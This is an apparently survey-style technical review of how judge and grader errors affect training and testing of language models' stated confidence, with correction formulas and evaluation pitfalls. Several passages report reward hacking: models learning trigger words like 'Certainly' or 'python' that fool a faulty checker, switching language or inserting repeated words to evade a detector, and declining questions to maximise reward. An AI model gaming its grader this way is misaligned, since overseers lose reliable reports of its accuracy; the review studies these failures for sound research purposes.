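Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs, with three unit tests for each problem. They flipped a known share of the test results during training, then scored the model on 90 other problems using the correct results. The model trained without flips averaged 0.890. Flipping all the results for a problem 20% of the time lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and doing so 30% of the time lowered it by about two. With 40% flips, the score dropped substantially. These estimates have wide margins, and the 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss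 of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The training method explains much of this tolerance. GRPO compares a group of programs for the same problem, so flipping all their results reverses the comparison. At a flip rate of 20%, 80% of groups push the model the right way and 20% push it the wrong way by the same amount, leaving 60% of the original signal. Independent flips do more damage because they can scramble the order within a group. Flipping 10% of individual test results cut the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.854, while flipping 10% of whole groups cut it to 0.891.

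Random grading errors do more harm when the results are used as confidence labels. If 20% of results are flipped at random, an answer that is right 90% of the time passes 74% of the time, and one that is right 10% of the time passes 26% of the time. A model trained on these results could write programs about as well as before, but its confidence in both kinds of answer would be off by 16 points.

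Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with judge models that predicted whether each program would pass.

| Grader during training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the small judge, the model's true score peaked early and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of the right results, but a larger share of the small judge's passes were wrong. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and say they can't tell which of the small judge's properties caused the difference. Whatever the cause, a rising pass rate with falling accuracy would make a model more confident as it got worse.

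#### Errors that a model can trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop progress or destroy the model's ability. The clearest examples come from Egashira and colleagues, who added simple faults to a correct arithmetic checker. One version passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another passed any answer that contained "python". A model trained with the correct checker got 85.6% of the problems right, compared with 64.3% for one trained with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% for one trained with the "python" fault.

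The difference depended on what the model wrote along with the trigger word. Models that learned to start with "Certainly!" usually still worked through the sum. Models that learned to use "python" wrote code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this by checking whether answers containing a trigger were more or less accurate than average before training. Triggers linked to worse answers led to collapse if they were common and mostly disappeared if they were rare.

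A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would go. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right number, on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it had a lower false pass rate at first, but training with it went worse.

Such errors would probably harm confidence more than accuracy. A model that learned to state almost 100% confidence because nearly every answer passed would be about 36 points overconfident with "Certainly" and 99 points overconfident with "python". These figures are predictions from the formula, since nobody has trained a model's confidence with these checkers.

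Gupta and Joshi report similar behavior with real judges. One judge tended to pass answers that opened with certain reasoning phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Labels fixed in advance or a judge in the loop

When the labels are fixed, a gold set drawn from the training answers describes the judge's errors on every label the model will see. In live training, the answers change as the model learns from the judge's rewards. False fails tend to become rarer because the model learns to avoid the kinds of right answers that get no reward, while false passes tend to become more common because it learns to write more of the kinds of wrong answers that are rewarded.

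Egashira and colleagues showed the first of these with a checker that failed every answer in English. Its false fail rate started close to 100% but dropped quickly as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo, the other model, kept using English but added repeated words that confused the language detector. In the experiments with trigger words, the false pass rate rose instead.

A strict judge can therefore become a lenient one during training. Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge starts with a false pass rate of 5% and a false fail rate of 30%. It passes 37.5% of all answers, so the model should be underconfident. If training raises the false pass rate to 40% and lowers the false fail rate to 5%, the judge passes 67.5%, and the model should be overconfident.

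Using a correct grader some of the time only partly solves this. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every ten steps restored accuracy in the runs that had stalled, while the runs that had collapsed needed one every two steps. But in most cases, the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker still passed nearly everything. If these grades were also used as confidence labels, an answer that was right 60% of the time would get an average label of 0.96 with a correct grade every ten steps and 0.80 with one every two.

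Training accuracy and confidence together can also cause overconfidence even when the judge makes no errors. Liu and Wang rewarded a model for true claims and added a Brier term for each claim. As the model improved, true claims increasingly outnumbered false ones, and about 95% of its stated confidences ended up above 0.9. AUROC stayed between 0.608 and 0.621, even when they compared more answers per question or gave the rarer false claims more weight.

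They attribute this to GRPO, which compares whole answers that contain different claims. Most of the difference in reward comes from which claims are true, so there is little signal about whether the confidence fits each claim. To address this, they used DPO on pairs that differ only in the confidences, which raised AUROC to 0.648. In the accuracy training that followed, they applied the reward only to the words of the claims, to preserve the confidences.

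Wang and colleagues describe another obstacle: reinforcement learning pushes on each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already writes it. They prove that if a model puts 99% of its probability on one value, the total push on all the values is at most 0.02 when rewards differ by at most 1. In their test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy after confidence training was 39.1% lower on hard math problems than on easy ones, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They fix this by first fine-tuning the model on labels that cover the whole range of confidence. The model learns its confidence from all the answers but its reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't copy mistakes.

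Fine-tuning on fixed labels before reinforcement learning also seems sensible when a judge supplies the labels, but the model's confidence would already reflect the judge's errors when reinforcement learning starts. To keep the judge's error rates steady after fine-tuning, a trainer can freeze the model's ability to answer and train only its confidence. Wang and colleagues include such a method among their baselines. The judge would still make mistakes, but the model couldn't increase its reward by writing answers that trigger them.

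### No direct test of judge quality

No published study appears to have trained the same model on labels from better and worse judges and then compared its stated confidence with human grades. Most work on long answers uses a single source of labels. Liu and Wang, for instance, use the same automatic fact-checker for the training labels and the test. Wu and colleagues avoid labeling each claim. They take the product, or the lowest, of a model's claim confidences as its confidence in the whole answer, and train that using one grade per answer. They don't test what happens when the grade is wrong.

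A few studies vary the grader but measure other outcomes. *TruthRL* (2025) trained a model to avoid false statements, using either a judge model or a rule-based checker as the grader. With the checker, the rate of false answers fell from 19.4% to 3.6%, but only because the model declined most questions. Its overall truthfulness score dropped from 37.2 to −3.6, probably because the checker marked many right answers wrong, so declining earned more reward than answering. If so, this is the reinforcement learning version of the underconfidence that a strict grader should produce.

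| Study | Graders compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *LoVeC* | GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B | Stated confidence, against GPT-4o's scores |
| Plesner and colleagues | Unit tests and two judge models | Accuracy, against unit tests |
| *TruthRL* | A judge model and a rule-based checker | Truthfulness and false answers |

The missing experiment would take fairly little work with LoVeC's models, because they can score any fixed text. The models trained on GPT-4o's labels and on Llama's could each score the 312 sentences that people have already graded, as long as those sentences weren't in the training data. A Brier score of 6 out of 100 suggests that a trained model's confidence typically differs from the grade by about 25 points. If the sentences' errors were independent, 312 sentences would be enough to estimate a model's average overconfidence to within about 3 points. But the sentences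 come from only 50 answers, and if errors within an answer were perfectly correlated, the margin would be about 7 points. A margin that wide could hide a gap like the one between the two judges after DPO, so a new study should have people grade a few sentences from each of several hundred answers.

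## Correcting for judge errors

If a trainer knows a judge's false pass and false fail rates, and these are the same for every kind of answer, simple arithmetic can undo the distortion. Otherwise the trainer needs better labels or must adjust the model's confidence after training. No published study appears to have tried these remedies on a model's stated confidence. The evidence for them comes from related problems, such as estimating a model's accuracy or training classifiers on faulty labels.

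### Correcting a pass rate

The judge's pass rate is q = a + (1 − a − b)p, as derived earlier. Solving for p gives the true accuracy of a group of answers:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the lenient judge (a = 0.20, b = 0.05), a group with a 60% pass rate has an accuracy of 0.40 / 0.75, or 53.3%. A trainer who labels answers by group, for example by type of question, can use 53.3% as the confidence label for that group. Humans only have to grade the gold set used to estimate a and b.

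The formula magnifies the noise in small groups. If 30 of 50 answers to a question pass, the pass rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, and dividing by 0.75 widens it to about 18 points. A group with a 15% pass rate gets an estimated accuracy of −6.7%. The trainer would have to raise that estimate to zero, and doing this for many small groups makes the average label too high.

The rates a and b are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, with n judged answers and a gold set of m₀ wrong and m₁ right answers:

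variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / J²

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 gold answers of each kind, the estimate of 53.3% has a margin of about 7 points. Judging an unlimited number of answers would reduce the margin only to 5.7 points, because two thirds of the variance comes from the gold set. Lee and colleagues simulated a worse judge (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) with 1,000 judged answers and 200 gold ones, and their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except when the true accuracy was near the value at which the judge's errors cancel.

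Having people grade 200 random answers without the judge would give a margin of 6.9 points, so the corrected judge adds almost nothing for one overall figure. Lee and colleagues show that when the two error rates are equal, correction can beat human grades alone only if J is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough for correction to do so. Correction is more useful when the same a and b apply to hundreds of groups that people couldn't grade separately.

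Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the formula above has a larger variance than the alternatives they compared. One of these, PPI++, starts from the human-graded accuracy on the gold set and adds λ times the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on the gold set. For a poor judge, λ is near zero, so the judge's verdicts barely affect the estimate. On user votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with human votes available for a tenth of the data, PPI++ and two similar methods gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The formula above gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the possible range.

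However, PPI++ assumes that the gold answers come from the same population as the answers whose accuracy is being estimated. If half the gold answers are right, the best λ for the lenient judge is about 0.77. In a group that is 90% right, the judge passes 87.5%, and PPI++ estimates an accuracy of 0.50 + 0.77 × (0.875 − 0.575), or 73%. The plain formula gives 90%. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulations where the gold set and the test set differed in accuracy. Confidence labels are only useful if some groups of answers are more accurate than others, so the plain formula is the better choice for assigning them, despite its wide intervals.

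### Error rates measured on other answers

The plain formula works only if a and b stay the same wherever the trainer applies it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they don't. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

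| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Plain formula, one pair of error rates for both models | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Plain formula, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++ | +0.149 | +0.137 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the estimate much worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the interval excluded zero, so the wrong result looked statistically significant. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but with Mistral Large as the judge the interval ran from −0.64 to +0.53, too wide to be useful.

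The judge slope J also depended on the subject. On Gemma's answers, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. A trainer who pooled the two subjects would correct the biology labels with rates that mostly describe mathematics. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. But a small difference doesn't make it safe to use the same rates for both models. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared rates gave Qwen a clear lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

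### Correcting the training labels

The same formula works on single verdicts. Let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

corrected label = (y − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the lenient judge, a pass becomes 0.80 / 0.75 = 1.067 and a fail becomes −0.20 / 0.75 = −0.267. These labels have the right averages, even though they fall outside the range of probabilities. A right answer passes 95% of the time, so its average label is 0.95 × 1.067 − 0.05 × 0.267 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so its average label is 0.20 × 1.067 − 0.80 × 0.267 = 0. Since the Brier loss is lowest at the average label, a model trained on these labels does best by stating its true chance of being right. For graded credit, the trainer subtracts the judge's offset from each score and divides by its slope.

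The correction makes the labels noisier, because dividing by J multiplies their variance by 1/J², which is 1.78 for the lenient judge and about 4 for the MATH-500 judge (J = 0.50). Training therefore needs more judged answers, though no more human grades. Clipping the labels to the range from 0 to 1 would undo the correction, because 1.067 would become 1 and −0.267 would become 0, the original verdicts. Supervised fine-tuning that writes the label out as text can't use the corrected labels either, because −27% isn't a valid confidence. The tokenized Brier score from ConfTuner accepts any number as a target.

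The alternative is to leave the verdict alone and convert the model's prediction. If the model states c, the trainer passes it through the judge's error rates before computing the loss:

loss = (a + (1 − a − b)c − y)²

A model that states 53.3% is then predicting a 60% pass rate, so its loss is lowest at 53.3% if the judge passes 60% of answers. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues proved in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) that both approaches lead to the model that clean labels would have given. They call inverting the loss "backward" correction and converting the prediction "forward" correction. In their tests on images and film reviews, forward correction did better.

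That advantage disappears when the loss is squared error and one pair of error rates applies to every answer. The forward loss is then J² times the loss on corrected labels, so the two differ only in the size of each training step. If the model states 0.9 and the lenient judge fails the answer, the loss on the corrected label is (0.9 + 0.267)² = 1.36 and the forward loss is 0.5625 times that, or 0.77. When each subject has its own error rates, forward correction does help, because it gives less weight to subjects in which the judge is poor.

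The difference is large with the logarithmic score. For a passed answer, the backward loss is −1.067 ln c + 0.067 ln(1 − c), which falls without limit as c approaches 1, so the model can keep lowering its loss by pushing its confidence in every passed answer toward 1. The forward loss is bounded because the converted prediction stays between 0.20 and 0.95. Forward correction is therefore the better choice for training like that of Kapoor and colleagues, where the model chooses between "i" and "ii".

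Even a correct formula can fail when data is limited. According to *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024), classifiers trained with forward correction eventually memorize the faulty labels, even when the trainer knows the true error rates. Similarly, a model learning to state its confidence can lower its loss by memorizing the judge's verdicts on answers it sees many times, and it will then state 100% or 0%. Stopping training early, using human-graded answers to decide when, limits this.

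#### Corrected labels in reinforcement learning

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) corrected for judge errors in the rewards used to train models to solve problems. They prove that judge errors shrink the learning signal by a factor of J but not the penalty for drifting from the original model, so training settles at a lower accuracy. Correcting the rewards from existing reward models raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. They used one pair of error rates for all questions and did not train the models' stated confidence.

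Correcting the labels can make a confidence reward favor deliberately wrong answers, depending on how the reward is written. Damani and colleagues use y − (c − y)², where y is the correctness label and c is the stated confidence. This equals 2cy − c² when y is 0 or 1, but the two can differ when y is a corrected label. With the strict checker from earlier (a = 0, b = 0.30), the corrected label is 1.43 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Under the first formula, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% earns −0.04 on average, less than the 0 earned by a surely wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the second formula, the same 30% answer earns p² on average, where p is its chance of being right. That is 0.09, the same as with perfect labels.

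### When errors depend on the answer

Both corrections use average error rates, so they can't account for a judge that grades some kinds of answer more leniently than others. The earlier judge passed 40% of fluent wrong answers but only 5% of plain ones, and its average false pass rate was 22.5%.

| | Fluent answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's pass rate | 67.5% | 50% |
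| Corrected with the average error rates | 62% | 38% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The average correction gets the overall level right, but it widens the false gap between the groups from 17.5 points to 24 and makes the model underconfident about plain answers, which were labeled correctly before. These errors would be hard to notice because the model's average confidence would match its accuracy.

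Separate error rates fix the problem if the trainer knows which features affect the judge's verdicts and can pay for a gold set in each group. But they can't correct the labels if the judge accepts every wrong answer that repeats a popular misconception. For those answers, a is 1 and J is zero or less, so the formula fails because the verdict carries no information. The trainer has to replace those labels with human grades or with grades from a judge that can look up the facts.

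### Using the judge's probability as the label

A pass-or-fail verdict discards how sure the judge was. If the judge's probability that an answer is right is reliable, it can serve directly as a soft label, and the model being trained learns the average probability for the answers it can't tell apart. Reliable soft labels vary less than pass-or-fail verdicts, and corrected labels vary more than either.

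Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built such a judge from a 27-billion-parameter model. It reads a problem and a solution, with no reference answer, and gives a probability to "correct" and "incorrect" without writing anything. They averaged over both orders of the options and then adjusted the result x with two fitted numbers, a scale s and a shift t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × ln(x / (1 − x)) + t

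They fitted s and t on 1,024 graded solutions that four other models wrote for mathematics problems. The scale was 1.04 and the shift was −0.56, so a raw 80% became 71% and a raw 50% became 36%.

They then froze these numbers and used the judge's probability as the reward while Qwen3-1.7B learned mathematics. Over the 25,600 solutions Qwen wrote in training, the judge's ECE was 0.074. The ECE was 0.141 for a plain judge that had the same base model, prompt and fitting procedure but took its probability from ordinary next-token predictions. The calibrated judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below Qwen's true accuracy throughout training, so Qwen had not learned to inflate it. Qwen's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward. The study did not train Qwen's stated confidence. It covered only mathematics, with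 one small model and one run per reward, and the judge belongs to the researchers' own company.

The judge's calibration did not hold on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that Qwen mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were right. Using those probabilities as confidence labels would have made Qwen about 11 points overconfident on the problems where low confidence matters most.

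A change in the share of right answers probably explains much of this. Of the solutions used for fitting, 36% were right. An adjustment fitted at one accuracy tends to give labels that are too high where accuracy is lower and too low where it is higher, as PPI++ did in the example above. Both of the judge's errors fit this pattern, since it was slightly too cautious on the full training set, where Qwen solved most problems. On programming problems, refitting with only 100 graded answers cut the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting for hard mathematics too, but did not test it there.

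#### Probes on the judge

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and by then the next-token probability of the verdict is a poor indicator of how hard the question was. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, instead trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the judge's internal state at its last token. They used a Brier loss, with a target of 1 if the judge's verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and left the judge itself unchanged.

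They trained on part of a dataset of about 23,000 pairs of responses with known preferences or correct answers, then tested on held-out pairs and on two other benchmarks. The table shows ECE for two of their judges.

| Test set | Llama 70B: stated confidence | Llama 70B: probe | Llama 8B: stated confidence | Llama 8B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out correctness pairs | 0.131 | 0.025 | 0.174 | 0.075 |
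| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.119 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.145 |

The probe was much better on the first two sets and worse on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's caution, and note that an overconfident judge looks well calibrated on easy questions. One would also expect this pattern from a probe trained on harder material. Asking the judge ten times and counting votes took about ten times as much computing and was usually less well calibrated than the probe.

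These judges chose between two responses, so the figures may not carry over to grading single answers. If the probe gives a verdict a 90% chance of being right, the label is 0.9 for a pass and 0.1 for a fail. Training the probe requires thousands of graded examples and access to the judge's internal state, which rules out judges available only through a company's API.

### Combining several judges

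Suppose a trainer has three judges whose errors are independent. Two are right 80% of the time and the third only 30%. The third is as informative as a judge that is right 70% of the time, because the trainer can reverse its votes. If a judge is right with probability w, a pass from it adds ln(w / (1 − w)) to the log-odds that the answer is right, and a fail subtracts the same amount. Starting from even odds, passes from the two better judges raise the probability that the answer is right to 94%. A fail from the third judge raises it further to 97%, while a pass lowers it to 87%. A majority vote would label the answer right in either case.

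Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that, under a proper scoring rule, an ideal predictor can't do worse with an extra judge, since it could always ignore the vote. A real predictor has to learn how much weight to give each judge from limited labels, so Li compared panels of 38 to 174 judges with their most accurate members on four benchmarks of paired responses. Both versions got the same final three-parameter adjustment, fitted on graded pairs. The full panel had the lower logarithmic loss in nearly every comparison, for example 0.006 against 0.013 for the best five judges on RewardBench 2. Li reports that it needed as few as 30 to 75 graded pairs.

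These losses are too small to trust without checking. On JudgeBench the full panel's loss was 0.016, meaning it typically gave the better response a probability of about 98%. Before the final step, the same panel picked the better response only 74% of the time, and its loss was 1.22. Rescaling one probability should not produce such a large improvement. The labels may have mostly listed the better response in the same position, in which case the adjustment could have learned that position. The argument for keeping weak judges is sound, but these figures are poor evidence of how much they help.

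Li's results before the final step are more believable. In those results, the best three judges had a lower loss than all 38 together (0.50 against 1.22). Adding up log-odds treats every vote as independent evidence, so when a large panel of judges shares the same mistakes, the combined estimate is far too confident.

Kohli's nine judges were wrong on about one in eleven of the items they agreed on. Treating their votes as independent would give every item they agreed on a label close to 1, while calibrating on human grades would give 0.91. That label is right on average, but the items the judges got wrong would also get 0.91. No weighting of the votes can find those items, because the votes on them are identical to the votes on the items the judges got right. A panel therefore helps most when its members see different information, for example when one has the reference answer and another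 has search results.

### Refitting on human-graded answers

All of these corrections act on the labels. After training, the trainer can also have people grade a sample of the model's new answers and fit an adjustment from stated confidence to the human grades. This corrects the whole error at once, including any part caused by an improper reward or by stopping training too soon.

With uniform errors, the model's stated confidence is a + Jp, a straight line in p. An ordinary linear regression of the human grades on the stated confidences therefore recovers the correction without measuring a or b. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it always leaves 50% at 50%, while a model trained by the lenient judge states 57.5% when the truth is 50%. The two-number adjustment that Agnihotri and Kapoor used comes closer but isn't exact. If it maps 27.5% back to 10% and 87.5% back to 90%, it maps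 57.5% to 43% instead of 50%. When the errors aren't uniform, the straight line isn't necessarily the better fit, and the trainer should compare both methods on graded answers held back from the fit.

A few hundred grades are enough to fit an adjustment with two parameters. Checking the adjustment at each confidence level takes more grades, since 100 answers at one level give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when half are right. The grades should cover the subjects people will ask the model about, because an adjustment fitted on easy questions will be wrong on hard ones. Unless the trainer fine-tunes the model again on the adjusted figures, a program has to replace the stated confidence in each reply with the adjusted figure.

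Refitting can't repair a bad ranking. The model that learned to trust fluent answers is slightly more confident in them than in plain ones, although fluent answers are right 40% of the time and plain ones 60%. An adjustment that keeps the order of confidences can at best give both about 50%, which is calibrated but doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check. Similarly, if a model states 100% confidence in 90 facts it knows and ten misconceptions it shares with the judge, refitting lowers all of them to 90%.

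For most trainers, the most sensible combination seems to be measuring a and b on the model's own answers, using forward correction during training, and refitting on fresh human grades afterwards. The numbers of human grades in the table are rough guides.

| Remedy | Human grades needed | Errors it handles | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a group's pass rate | A few hundred, with both right and wrong answers | Uniform | Small groups, a low J, or error rates borrowed from other answers |
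| Corrected labels or forward correction | The same gold set, but more judged answers | Uniform, or separate rates for each known group | Errors that follow unmeasured features; memorized verdicts |
| Judge's calibrated probability | About 100 to 1,000 for each kind of question | The judge's general over- or underconfidence | Questions much harder or easier than those used for the fit |
| Probe on the judge | Thousands | Verdicts the judge is internally unsure of | Mistakes made with full confidence; judges with no access to internal states |
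| Several judges, weighted and calibrated | From under 100 to several hundred | Errors that the judges don't share | Wrong answers that every judge passes |
| Refit on human grades | A few hundred from the finished model | The level of confidence, whatever the cause | Wrong ranking; new subjects; later changes to the model |

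## Testing the trained model when the test is also graded by a judge

Most published tests of stated confidence use a judge to grade the answers. Often the same judge also supplied the training labels, as GPT-4o did for most of LoVeC's models. A test that reuses the training judge can't detect errors the model learned from that judge.

The lenient judge from earlier passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. If it also grades the test, its pass rates equal the confidence the model learned from it, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

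| True chance of being right | Stated confidence | Judge's pass rate on the test | Gap by the judge's grades | Gap by correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 0 | 17.5 points too high |
| 50% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0 | 7.5 points too high |
| 90% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 | 2.5 points too low |

If the three groups are the same size, the judge-trained model has an ECE of zero by the judge's grades and 0.092 by correct grades. Suppose a second model is equally accurate, but its stated confidence matches its true accuracy in each group (10%, 50% and 90%). By the judge's grades, this calibrated model has an ECE of 0.092 and a worse Brier score than the judge-trained model, 0.197 against 0.184. By correct grades, its Brier score is better, 0.143 against 0.156. The judge-graded test therefore favors the wrong model, and adding more questions only makes the wrong result look more certain.

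The same test can hide that a model's confidence ranks answers badly. In the earlier example, fluent answers were right 40% of the time and plain ones 60%, but because the judge was lenient, the model learned to state 62% and 59% confidence. If half the answers are fluent, the model's AUROC is 0.52 by the judge's grades, slightly better than chance. By correct grades it is 0.40, so a reader would do better to trust the lower-confidence answers.

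### What a second judge can reveal

Using a different judge for the test helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. For calibration, the judges must differ in how often they pass wrong answers or fail right ones; erring on different answers isn't enough. Suppose both judges pass 20% of wrong answers and fail 5% of right ones, but make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are right, the judges disagree on about 21% of all answers. Yet each judge passes 57.5% overall, so the model's ECE measured with the second judge is still zero.

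A stricter judge would show a gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, but the gap might be the wrong size. If the judge passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 15% of right ones, it passes 45% of these answers, and the model looks 12.5 points overconfident when the true figure is 7.5. The two judges' pass rates alone don't show which judge is closer to the truth.

If the training judge and the test judge both share a misconception with the model, the test won't reveal it. Kohli's judges shared many mistakes even though they came from different model families, so choosing a judge from another developer reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

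### How much the grader changes published results

Three studies have measured how results change when a different grader marks the same answers. All three tested *confidence estimators*, methods that estimate an existing model's confidence from its probabilities, internal states or repeated answers. None tested a model trained on judge labels, so the studies show how much the choice of grader affects test results, but not how much training on a judge's labels distorts a model's confidence.

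*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two graders, ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge, on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three question sets. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the paper counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.3. The table shows results on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. eRank estimates confidence from the model's internal states, perplexity from its token probabilities, and semantic entropy from how much the meaning varies over ten sampled answers.

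| Estimator and model | AUROC, word overlap | AUROC, judge | Reported fall | Share of the skill above chance that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank, Llama | 0.825 | 0.632 | 30.6% | 59% |
| eRank, Mistral | 0.925 | 0.678 | 36.4% | 58% |
| Perplexity, Mistral | 0.852 | 0.584 | 45.9% | 76% |
| Semantic entropy, Llama | 0.778 | 0.742 | 4.8% | 13% |

Each reported fall is the difference between the two scores divided by the lower, judge-graded one. The last column may be more informative, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On Llama's answers, eRank dropped from first to fourth of six estimators under the judge. Some estimators scored higher under the judge, so grading by word overlap didn't inflate every score.

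Answer length explains much of eRank's apparent performance. ROUGE-L almost always marked answers longer than 100 tokens wrong, even when they were right, and eRank's scores correlated with length (0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral). An estimator that tracks length can therefore predict ROUGE-L's labels even if it measures correctness poorly. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, raised an AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964. eRank only happened to share one of ROUGE-L's biases, and a model trained on a biased grader's labels is much more likely to pick up that grader's biases.

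The judge graded more accurately than ROUGE-L but still made mistakes. Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers, deliberately including some on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. They confirmed 74% of the errors that the judge reported and 40% of those that ROUGE-L reported. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, therefore marked a fair number of right answers wrong in this difficult sample, so 0.632 may not be eRank's true score either.

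Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out which grading errors change a comparison. If the grader flips each label at random with probability e, then:

AUROC with flipped labels = AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e

If the judge misgrades a random 10% of answers, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and a true 0.70 as 0.66, so the better method still wins. These figures are exact when half the answers are right. The loss is larger when most answers are right, and at 90% right the 0.80 is measured as about 0.65. Errors that depend on the answer can change which method scores higher. The size of this effect depends on how many answers the judge misgrades and how differently each method ranks those answers from the rest.

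Choosing the grader after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each confidence estimator ranked in the top three, using an average over many judges as the standard. They then counted again using the grader and settings that most favored that estimator. Perplexity's top-three rate rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. The rate for answer length, which doesn't estimate confidence, rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

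Their remedy is to calculate the AUROC separately for several combinations of judge model and prompt and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a result could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten added little. Averaging reduces the random variation from the choice of judge, but not any leniency that the judges share. Suppose three judges each fail 5% of right answers but pass 15%, 20% and 25% of wrong ones, respectively. If half of a model's answers are right, the judges pass 55%, 57.5% and 60% of them. If the model states 57.5% confidence, the average gap between its confidence and the three pass rates is only 1.7 points, although it is 7.5 points overconfident.

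Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 estimators, then repeated part of the analysis with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge instead of Llama-3.1-70B. The repeat covered three tasks, with three answering models each. The estimators kept nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.906 and 0.995 in the nine comparisons.

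The labels themselves were much less stable. For Mistral's long answers, the two judges gave the same right-or-wrong label only 71.86% of the time, although they worked from the same list of claims and the same evidence. On short answers, the model's measured accuracy depended on the judge:

| Answering model | Accuracy by the Llama judge | Accuracy by the Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.4% of 1,767 answers | 10.4% of 1,489 answers |
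| Llama 2 13B | 13.1% of 1,923 answers | 16.0% of 1,718 answers |
| Mistral 7B | 13.8% of 1,955 answers | 14.7% of 1,870 answers |

Each judge received the same 2,000 answers per model, but Agnimo and colleagues left out those that the judge marked as refusals or could not verify, and Qwen put far more answers in these categories than the other judge did. As a result, a confidence that was perfectly calibrated against one judge's grades could be three points off against the other's, while the AUROC hardly changed. They add that changing the judge shows how sensitive the results are to that choice, not whether the labels are correct, because neither judge had been checked against people.

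### How a public benchmark does it

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is a well-known benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions with short or multiple-choice answers. The model is asked for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The judge, o3-mini, receives the question, the response and the reference answer. It copies out the final answer and the confidence, explains any meaningful difference from the reference, and marks the answer correct with a yes or no. The judge is told not to solve the problem or argue for another answer, which should keep its own beliefs out of the grade.

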